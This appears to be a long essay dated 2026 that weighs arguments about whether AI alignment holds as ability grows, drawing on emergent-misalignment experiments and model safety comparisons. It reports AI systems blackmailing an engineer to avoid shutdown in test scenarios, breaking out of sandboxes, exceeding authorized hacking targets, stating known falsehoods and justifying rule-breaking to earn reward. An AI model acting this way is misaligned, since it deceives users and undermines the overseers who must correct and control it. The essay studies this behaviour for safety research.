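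On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and credits AI with speeding up science and helping to find treatments. But they say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

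*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the post's warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This goes well beyond the 2025 essay, in which solving alignment cleared the way for cheap superintelligence for everyone. The warning also counts against Clymer's chain of successors, which could end with a well-meaning AI that no person can check. Altman now seems to expect welcome surprises only if developers solve alignment and also keep AI from getting too far ahead of people.

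Optimism helps Altman sell AI, so his caution is probably the better guide to what he believes. Still, a proposal that names no first limit and no way to enforce one puts little burden on OpenAI. The company's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models is stronger evidence, since OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position.

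## The case that surprises from superintelligence will be mostly unwelcome

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that some things about a mind far smarter than ours are easy to predict. They are answering a common objection to their warnings, that nobody can predict what such a mind will do. For example, anyone who plays chess against the program Stockfish 17 can predict that it will win, even though predicting its moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish.

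The Elo formula likewise gives a player's expected score without predicting any moves. For a player rated 1,200 points above an opponent, that score is 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares think that as AI gets smarter, its individual steps will become harder to predict, but its success at whatever it is aiming for will become easier to predict.

### Why unpredictability settles nothing

A surprising move is also evidence about the result. If you are playing against Stockfish and it gives up its queen for no reason you can see, your position is probably worse than you thought. If Stockfish is choosing moves for your side, the same sacrifice is good news. Whether a superintelligence's surprises are welcome therefore depends on its goals. One that shared people's goals would still surprise them constantly, but usually in ways they were glad about.

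The real world is less predictable than a chess game. A chess program has one goal, which its programmers chose, and it can see the whole board. The limits that Amodei lists, such as slow experiments and missing data, would hold back a hostile AI as well as a helpful one. And if an AI pursued different goals in different situations, people could predict little about the outcome just from knowing that it was smart.

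Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when dangerous AI will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they recall that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready in six years. They add that superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July. Declining to give a date is reasonable, but it makes their prediction of catastrophe hard to test, because every year without a catastrophe is compatible with it.

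Yudkowsky and Soares would be pleasantly surprised if humanity survived superintelligence. If their argument is right, the surprises will be unwelcome for everyone who expects superintelligence to do roughly what its developers intend.

### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Both men work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that human extinction is the expected outcome if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

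Developers judge a model by its behavior, but many different goals can produce the same behavior in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this on a small scale with a video game. They trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same rewards during training as looking for the coin.

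*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the usual argument that a superintelligence's goals will probably be incompatible with human survival. Of the vast number of goals it could have, only a tiny fraction would allow people to survive. Unless there is good reason to think that training selects strongly for those goals, we should expect the AI to have others. It could endanger people without hating them. A page from the Future of Life Institute notes that a capable enough system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because this helps it complete its task, whatever the task is.

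The institute also explains why greater ability makes a slightly wrong goal more dangerous. If an AI's goal depends on only some of the things people care about, maximizing it will often push the others to extremes.

### A target that fails when the options change

Imagine an AI that recommends treatments for chronic pain. Its developers train it to maximize the pain relief that patients report. The scores below are invented.

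| Treatment | Reported pain relief (the AI's target) | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise advice | 2 | 2 |
| Physiotherapy | 4 | 4 |
| A better-suited painkiller | 6 | 5 |
| New: a treatment that repairs the nerve | 8 | 9 |
| New: a drug that ends pain and every other feeling | 10 | −50 |

Only the first three treatments exist during training. The AI ranks them as patients would, so no test that uses them could reveal a problem. A more capable AI then invents the nerve treatment, which is a very welcome surprise. A still more capable one discovers the drug and recommends it to everybody. Both discoveries come from pursuing the same flawed target, so the first was no evidence that the second would be welcome.

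A more thorough search makes this kind of failure more likely, even if the AI's goal stays the same. Suppose one in every thousand new options is a trap like the drug, and any trap scores higher than every good option. An AI that examines 10 new options and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 1 percent chance of choosing a trap. With 100 options the chance is about 10 percent, with 1,000 it is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 percent.

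Developers could fix this fault by adding the patient's other feelings to the target, and a clinical trial would presumably catch the problem anyway. But developers would have to think of every such omission, or notice each one before it did serious damage. The example also assumes that the AI maximizes a single crude score. An AI that had learned a broad idea of what is good for patients would reject the drug, so much depends on what the AI learns in training.

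### What counting goals can show

The best-known reply to the counting step is that the same reasoning would also predict failures that don't happen. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use this reply against the fear that AIs will scheme by behaving well in training so that they can pursue their own plans later. The reply also applies to other arguments that count goals.

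Their main example is a neural network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost every other problem. Such networks learn to add, even though someone who reasoned by counting these possibilities would expect them to memorize the examples and fail on anything new.

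Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that memorize their training data and fail on new examples, by rewarding them for doing badly on new examples. These networks fit their training data almost perfectly but did little better than guessing on anything else, and their parameters were often similar to those of good networks. Ordinary training still avoided them and reached 98.5 percent accuracy. Training evidently favors some networks strongly over others, so counting the bad alternatives does little to predict which one it will find.

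Belrose and Pope also doubt that searching intensely for plans that score well on a flawed measure leads to catastrophe. They describe a hospital system that looks for the surgical plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, as judged by a program trained on past cases. They expect that if it searched hard enough, it would tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, because nothing in the past cases would give that plan an especially good score. A useless plan is much easier to notice than a blackmail plot, although a patient who needed the operation could still die.

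This reply works against arguments that treat the share of possible goals that are bad as the probability of a bad AI. It is weaker against the more careful version, which already makes an exception for training that selects strongly for good goals. In the addition example, the new problems resembled the old ones and the researchers knew the right answers. Nobody knows the right answers for choices that only a superintelligence will face. Langosco's coin experiment also shows that a model can learn the wrong rule in training. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the error, but the researchers had to know that the coin's position mattered.

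### The sharp left turn

An AI that seemed to have good goals in every test its developers ran might still lose them as its ability grows, or turn out never to have had them. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls this the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI will become capable in fields far from its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, and that the same change will reveal that its alignment was shallow.

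He imagines a company that trains AI in video games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. The company decides that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. The reasoning skills it learned still work, but it starts to resist shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from reaching its goals.

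Soares thinks ability will carry over better than alignment because there is a common core to good reasoning but no similar core to good goals. An engineer who misunderstands steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for, so many kinds of training teach the same lessons about steel. But a sound bridge stands equally well under ambulances and tanks, so its success doesn't push the engineer toward either purpose.

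Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), reviews the arguments on both sides and suggests how such a turn could happen. Science progresses when people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. Mathematicians who spend a month in a building with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics, without being given new data. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that its developers had never considered. Like the AI in the pain example, it would keep facing choices that its training had not covered, and its own discoveries would create them.

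When Byrnes wrote this, he thought public models lacked this ability to any significant degree, and he noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. AI has since solved the Riemann hypothesis, as Landymore mentions. But software can check a formal proof with certainty, and Byrnes is more concerned with fields such as law, business and military strategy, where an AI would have to judge for itself whether an idea makes sense. The advances in mathematics therefore don't show that the turn has begun, though they remove one reason for thinking it was far away.

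### Evolution as evidence

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which worked well for that purpose. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not make it their overriding goal, and they invented condoms to prevent it.

Quintin Pope thinks evolution is too different from AI training to support this conclusion, and Byrnes agrees that it is a poor match. Evolution shaped the genome, which is more like the code that sets up a training run, while what a person learns over a lifetime is more like the training itself. Byrnes therefore replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional demigod who designed people's basic drives 100,000 years ago, tested her design in the Africa of that time and returns in 2025. She gave people a taste for sweet things so that they would eat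 well, but she finds them eating ice cream, and some take drugs to weaken the appetite she designed. The love of novelty that was meant to make them explore their surroundings now leads them to stay indoors and explore the worlds of video games.

Ev is surprised, but it isn't clear that she should be unhappy. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace point out that humans have not gone extinct and that most still want children. Byrnes answers that whether she should be unhappy depends on what she was trying to achieve. If people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might not mind, or she might consider it a disaster. The story is therefore better evidence that developers will be surprised than that they will regret the result.

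Ev also left people alone for 100,000 years, while developers can watch an AI, stop it and retrain it. Byrnes accepts that this is an important difference. He doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, since no study of people today would show what humanity will want in the distant future. Supervision during use could help much more, if people can keep up with what the AI is doing.

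*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, complains that the book relies on the evolution analogy and offers no theory that data could refute. The complaint is largely fair. In 2022, Soares wrote that correct answers to moral questions would not reassure him, and conceded that people had already seen most of the early warning evidence he expected. He did say that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he could not say in advance what those levels were, so nobody else can apply that test.

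### Models that understand human values

Pope and the researcher Beren Millidge argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will cover many things that nobody knows how to do yet.

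Today's models make this claim more plausible. One commenter on Byrnes's review points out that these models learn from millions of personal stories, court decisions and thousands of books of philosophy, whereas evolution gave people only a few crude drives. Another commenter argues that goals based on concepts carry over to new situations better than goals based on sensations such as sweetness. A model that understood a patient's welfare well and acted on that understanding would reject the drug that removes all feeling, even if it had never seen a similar drug.

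Pessimists answer that understanding a goal is different from adopting it. For example, people who understand evolution don't usually try to have as many children as possible. That is true, but Ev's first humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so she could not have made it their goal. Developers can train a model on concepts it already has, which makes the human case a much weaker guide to AI than Soares suggests.

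Byrnes agrees that developers could try to make the right concept an AI's explicit goal, but he worries that the goal might not survive repeated changes in how the AI understands the world. For example, it is unclear what counts as a patient's welfare if the AI can redesign the patient's mind. No AI has yet kept a human concept intact through many such changes, and Byrnes leans toward pessimism.

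### Correcting errors between steps

Developers don't have to foresee every fault if they can correct each model before they build the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach as treating safety as a science, with the company learning from the models it releases as well as from theory. AIs may not need perfect human values either. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith criticizes one of the central arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and his own plan requires only enough control over AIs' motivations and options for people to use the AIs' work safely.

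Mistakes are easier to correct when AI improves in small steps. A commenter on Byrnes's review cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining rises as the 20th power of the accuracy a developer wants. Kaplan's scaling law has the same form. With an exponent of 0.05, it implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. More computing power alone should therefore produce gradual progress, although better methods could speed it up.

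Byrnes replies that an AI might improve without a new training run of the usual kind. Human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, yet in that time people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons. An AI that kept learning after release could likewise gain abilities it lacked when it passed its pre-release tests. Its developer would have to keep testing it during use, which is feasible only if people can test it faster than it improves.

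Lessons from weaker models may also stop applying. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, compares studying today's AI to doing medical research only on lab mice, because the models may be too weak to show the behavior that matters. It also compares people dealing with AI to King Lear, who could not test his daughters' real intentions before he gave them power. The mouse comparison is less apt than it was, because current models show some of the relevant behavior, including deception and attacks on computer systems. The Lear comparison still holds, because researchers cannot safely give an AI the power to take over and then see what it does.

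Even a small risk adds up over several rounds of correction. Suppose the first of ten generations of models has a 5 percent chance of causing harm that nobody can undo. If the risk stays at 5 percent, the chance of at least one such disaster over all ten is 40 percent. If each round of corrections halves the risk, the total is about 10 percent. If the risk doubles each time, the total passes 90 percent by the fifth generation. Developers have survived their failures so far and learned from them, which is encouraging for models of about today's ability but much weaker evidence about a model that could stop people from correcting it.

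### Alignment without control

Altman and Brockman warn of a problem that would remain even if developers gave AI exactly the right goals. As Faisal explains, people might be unable to monitor or steer a system far beyond their understanding.

Relying on a superintelligent AI may be like having an honest and brilliant trustee manage a family's money. The family grows rich, but nobody in it can follow the trustee's methods. When they see a strange investment, they can't tell whether it is clever or a mistake, or whether the trustee's judgment has started to fail. They have the legal right to dismiss the trustee, but they are not really in control because they can't tell when they should use it.

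A perfectly aligned AI might also not stay aligned. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can anticipate every situation a general AI will meet, and that its values could change as it learns. It adds that people and AI will typically lack the shared concepts they would need to agree on values, much as people and other animals lack them. If that is right, people could not be sure that an aligned AI had stayed aligned.

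An obedient AI would not solve the whole problem. Byrnes thinks, for example, that the risks of research on dangerous viruses far outweigh its benefits, yet governments allow it and often fund it. An AI that followed their wishes would help with it. If the AI instead talked governments out of the research, it would be acting on its own judgment, and an AI that persuasive could also convince them of things that are false. People would then have to trust its judgment without being able to check it.

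People can often check a result without understanding how someone reached it. A clinical trial can show that a drug works when nobody knows why, and weaker AI systems could help people check the work of stronger ones. Such checks work well for drugs and much of engineering, but poorly for decisions whose results appear only after decades or can't be reversed, such as how to redesign an economy or who should have military power.

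Another possible reply is that control matters less than OpenAI thinks. Each generation already leaves the world to the next without knowing what it will do. Byrnes considers giving AI humanlike social and moral drives and then accepting whatever it decides, though he calls this a cop-out and doesn't think current training leads there by default. But OpenAI says its core belief is that people should remain in control of the future. The limits it proposes could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin says OpenAI leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

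OpenAI's argument supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky and Soares's. It is no reason to expect an aligned superintelligence to do harm often, and most of its surprises could well be welcome. But people would find its mistakes late, or never. A mistake that does the same amount of damage every month does 120 times as much harm if people take ten years to find it instead of one month.

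## Whether good behavior carries over when ability jumps

In his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says he thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, even though he considers the overall problem unsolved. He thinks choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what a typical person would want would be a fairly close call.

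Hubinger can hold both opinions because alignment learned at one level of ability may not last at the next. Optimists and pessimists disagree more about this than about how today's models behave. Garriga-Alonso and Clymer expect good behavior to carry over to a slightly more capable model, or to fade slowly enough for developers to repair it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail once an AI has options that its training never covered, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn."

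Whether good behavior carries over depends largely on how unfamiliar the new options are. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a program to recognize forks. A program that has seen many ordinary forks will probably recognize a similar one, but a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. Most safety tests resemble the ordinary fork, while training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when it runs the world is more like the wooden one. Researchers can at least study, on a small scale, how far behavior spreads from one kind of situation to another.

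### What insecure code did to the rest of a model

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. About 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent. The model said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and deceived users. In his introduction to an interview with Evans, Qureshi gives other examples from research by Evans's team. Models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's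 cabinet to an imaginary dinner party and wrote a story about killing Einstein in his crib.

In two control experiments, copies trained on secure code did not develop the problem, and neither did copies trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason, such as a computer security class. So flawed code alone was not the cause. The most likely explanation is that the model learned something about the kind of assistant that would hide flaws from a user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

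Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open models they tested, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with four families of models, including some much newer models, and 30 answers to each of the eight questions. Training on insecure code made the answers less aligned in all four families.

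### Two ways to read the result

If a little training in one bad habit makes a model worse in general, we can hope that a little training in good habits makes it better in general, including in situations nobody anticipated. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this. The researchers took a model that had gone bad after training on insecure code and suppressed the misbehavior with a small number of correct examples, even when the examples came from a different subject. They warn, however, that this shows only that one type of misalignment is easy to fix.

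The worrying reading is that a few thousand examples on a narrow subject can change a model's behavior everywhere. Developers use many kinds of training to make models more capable, and they can't check what every example suggests about the assistant's character. Even harmless data can have bad effects. An internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked, and extra training on benign text from people made this problem worse.

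Retraining can also appear to fix misalignment on the usual tests without fully removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions fell nearly to zero. But when the researchers added instructions that resembled the original coding data, a substantial share of the model's answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned.

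Both readings are partly right. The experiments are evidence that training teaches a model more than a long list of separate habits, which is a reason to hope that good behavior will carry over to new situations. But they also show that further training can undo an aligned model's good behavior, and that a model can behave well in one context and badly in another.

In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares consider Betley's experiment minor good news, because weak AIs may turn out to be more useful than they had expected. But they give two reasons why it is weak evidence about superintelligence.

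They doubt that the model has learned what goodness really is. It may, for instance, put too much weight on what people find socially acceptable. They mention that Llama 2, an older model, refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A slightly wrong idea of goodness does little harm in a weak model, but like the flawed target in the pain example, it could lead to disaster when a superintelligence pursues it as hard as it can.

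They also argue that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. Today's models switch easily between characters, so their behavior depends on whatever inside the model selects the character. The *Conditional misalignment* results fit this argument well, since changing the instructions was enough to bring the bad character back. The argument about a flawed concept of goodness is harder to test. Llama 2, which refused to discuss gutting fish, had a poor idea of goodness, but it was also much weaker than current models, and the concept may improve with ability.

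### Training on reasons instead of examples

Developers who want good behavior to spread need to know which training spreads it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic. They started with a failure in the company's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

The researchers traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations in which the model could not use tools. This had worked while people mostly used Claude for chatting, but the good behavior did not fully carry over once Claude could read email and act on its own. Claude seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story would do.

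Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three invented dilemmas that gave it a reason to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does nothing wrong | 30 million | 15% |
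| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Thousands of examples of correct behavior in almost the same situation helped surprisingly little, while examples that included good reasons helped much more. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and Claude had no tools, yet they worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. Their quality was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewriting, the model misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

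In a broader automated assessment, training on dilemmas similar to the three test dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Public models show the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Training on the test therefore hid evidence of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place.

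Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

Some findings support Yudkowsky and Soares's point about characters. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had not fully made the model take on its intended character.

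The good effects lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but Kutasov and colleagues tested this with tasks meant to teach harmlessness. They don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models. Anthropic has used the methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the researchers say they have no systematic evidence about how well the methods work as models become more capable.

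Seven months later, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). His team studies the inner workings of the company's models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Lindsey's remark is compatible with Kutasov's results, because Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after many attempts. Their unsuccessful attempts look much like what Lindsey describes. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can find training that carries over, but only by trying methods and testing the model in situations they kept out of training. Nobody can run such tests in advance for situations that only a much more capable model will face.

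### Why developers cannot predict what will carry over

Pachocki calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, he distinguishes two kinds of alignment a developer might want. Goal alignment means that an AI tries to do what someone has asked, which includes working out what they meant. Value alignment means that it holds broad principles, such as honesty, and applies them sensibly when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, because future AIs will have to keep human values whether or not they think people are watching.

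Developers use two main kinds of training to instill good behavior. One makes it part of reinforcement learning. While the model works on its tasks, a grader, usually another AI, checks its actions against written principles and rewards it for following them. Pachocki says this can be very effective in the average case, but its effectiveness depends on which situations the training covers and how well the model extends what it learned to new ones. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits that their training had taught them to respect in other situations.

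The other approach uses the many descriptions of good and bad characters that the model learned from in pretraining. A developer writes documents that encourage the model to take on a good character, as Anthropic did with its stories. The danger is that if later training rewards the model heavily enough for reaching very hard goals, the model can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal, much as people talk themselves into a convenient decision.

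Suppose a model has learned to respect the limits of its assignment, and its developer then trains it on security puzzles that it rarely solves. In a few attempts, it looks outside the permitted area, reasons that its user would surely want the puzzle solved, and gets the reward. Each success reinforces both going outside the limits and the reasoning used to justify it. The model may still talk about respecting limits afterward. Kutasov's test of whether good effects last used reinforcement learning toward harmlessness, so it does not rule out this kind of failure.

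Pachocki argues that there is no satisfactory theory of generalization because people don't design a model's inner workings. Training repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times, and the result is too complex for anyone to describe as a whole, though researchers can study small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists study parts of the brain. More capable models also work with more abstract ideas and in less familiar settings, including among other AIs, so a theory has more to explain. He concludes that testing whether alignment methods work may now matter even more than the methods themselves.

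*You Are What You Eat* (2025) proposes that such a theory should explain how training data shape a model's internal structure, and how that structure determines the model's behavior in new situations. Most alignment methods work by changing the training data. With such a theory, researchers might have predicted, for example, that 3 million tokens of advice would do more for Claude than 30 million tokens of near copies of the test. Kutasov and colleagues were surprised to find this by experiment.

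### Comparing each model with the one before

Without a theory, the most direct evidence comes from checking whether models have behaved worse as they became more capable. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model of that name, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability (higher is better)** | | |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
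| Turning known software flaws into working attacks | 78.5% | 100% |
| **Misbehavior (lower is better)** | | |
| Going beyond the authorized target in a hacking task | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe results when using a computer, on tasks chosen to provoke them | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Trying to get around a refused permission | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| Misleading claims about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

Astra was more capable and behaved better on every measure here. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment gets steadily worse as ability grows. It is weaker evidence against Soares, who expects good behavior to hold until an AI reaches some level of ability that he can't specify.

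The most impressive improvement, from 48 percent to zero, calls for some caution because OpenAI built that test after the attack on Hugging Face to look for the same kind of behavior, so it knew what it wanted to fix. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives a broader comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior. That is real progress, but a much smaller gain than on the test inspired by the attack. This may be because, as Kutasov's results suggest, a repair often works best in situations like the one that prompted it.

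But OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI also shelved Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests. So a developer can't assume that the next model will behave better just because the last one did.

Anthropic's record is mixed as well. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 behaved about as well as Opus 4.8, a less capable model. But it found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false. Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1, did better on OpenAI's computer-use test, causing unsafe results in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.3 percent for Fable 5.

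Mythos 5.2, released in November, brought greater ability and an improvement in at least one kind of behavior. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it was also less likely in controlled tests to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Whether a model stays within its limits already matters outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people.

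Such scores are harder to interpret when models suspect they are being tested. Transformer quotes the outside evaluator Apollo Research as saying that Astra's low rates of misbehavior are not substantial evidence either way.

A lower rate of misbehavior doesn't necessarily mean less harm. Evans points out that with a billion users, even a one in 1,000 chance of serious misbehavior would affect a great many people. That works out to about a million. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises by half. A model can also show no failures in testing and still fail occasionally. One that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 independent test scenarios in a row.

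These comparisons also can't separate good behavior that carried over from good behavior that the developer retaught. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for Astra range from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The figures therefore show that OpenAI could make a more capable model behave better, but not how Sol would have behaved if OpenAI had only made it more capable. Retraining may be enough while ability rises in modest steps that are months apart. If a model gained a great deal of ability in a single training run, or kept learning after release, people would have to rely much more on good behavior carrying over.

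### Results that would change each side's mind

The most useful experiment would keep the alignment training the same while ability rises. A developer could train a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power, give each the same alignment data, and test them in situations that nobody had used to design that data. To check Pachocki's worry about distorted reasoning, it could then train each model further on very hard goals and repeat the tests.

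If misbehavior stayed flat or fell over a hundredfold increase in computing power, pessimists who expect behavior to worsen gradually would be wrong. Those who expect a sudden failure should become somewhat less confident, especially if the models tested included a clear jump in ability. If misbehavior rose, optimists would have to rely on fixing it. Suppose three successive models misbehaved in 2, 3 and 4.5 percent of cases. If the rate kept growing by half with each model, it would pass 50 percent after six more models.

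Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A series of models with small gaps in scale would show whether that happens within the range it covers, but could provide little evidence about larger models.

Researchers could also deliberately repeat what happened by accident with Claude 4. They would train a model to behave well without a whole category of options, such as ways to change its own monitoring, and add that category only in the final test. Kutasov's advice experiment is a small, encouraging example, because training in plain conversation improved behavior in tasks with tools. Success with several unrelated kinds of options, at several levels of ability, would be much stronger evidence for the optimists. Repeated failure would suggest that developers have to foresee each new option, which they can't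 do for a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about characters suggests also testing whether more capable models behave equally well under any name and give the same answers about their own beliefs as about Claude's. If they did, it would be harder to argue that their goodness is only a character they play. The evidence would be strongest if developers had not trained specifically for these results. If the differences in behavior and answers were larger in more capable models, that would support the pessimists.

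Optimists should also change their minds if serious faults begin to survive repeated attempts to fix them. So far, developers have sometimes taken only months to reduce faults they found, as OpenAI did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If a serious fault lasted through three or four models despite determined efforts to fix it, Garriga-Alonso's expectation that existing methods will probably be enough would look much weaker.

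None of these experiments gives a model a real chance to take control, which limits how reassuring a good result can be. The blackmail scenarios have the same limitation, so anyone who counts them as evidence about superintelligence should also give some weight to good results from similar tests.

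## The surprises of 2025 and 2026, and how to weigh good against bad

Researchers design laboratory tests so that little can go wrong. Outside the laboratory, AI surprised many people in 2026 and left some of them worse off. Eight cases are documented well enough to compare. They range from a proof of the most famous conjecture in mathematics to the breach of a government health portal.

### Hundreds of results in one day

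On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems in mathematics and related fields. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 percent. About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

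Many mathematicians were astonished. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a reaction from Tim Santens, who had thought that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found one of his favorite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems.

It is harder to say which forecast the release beat. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45 percent success rate. Anyone who expected that rate to hold for the new problems would have found the October results disappointing.

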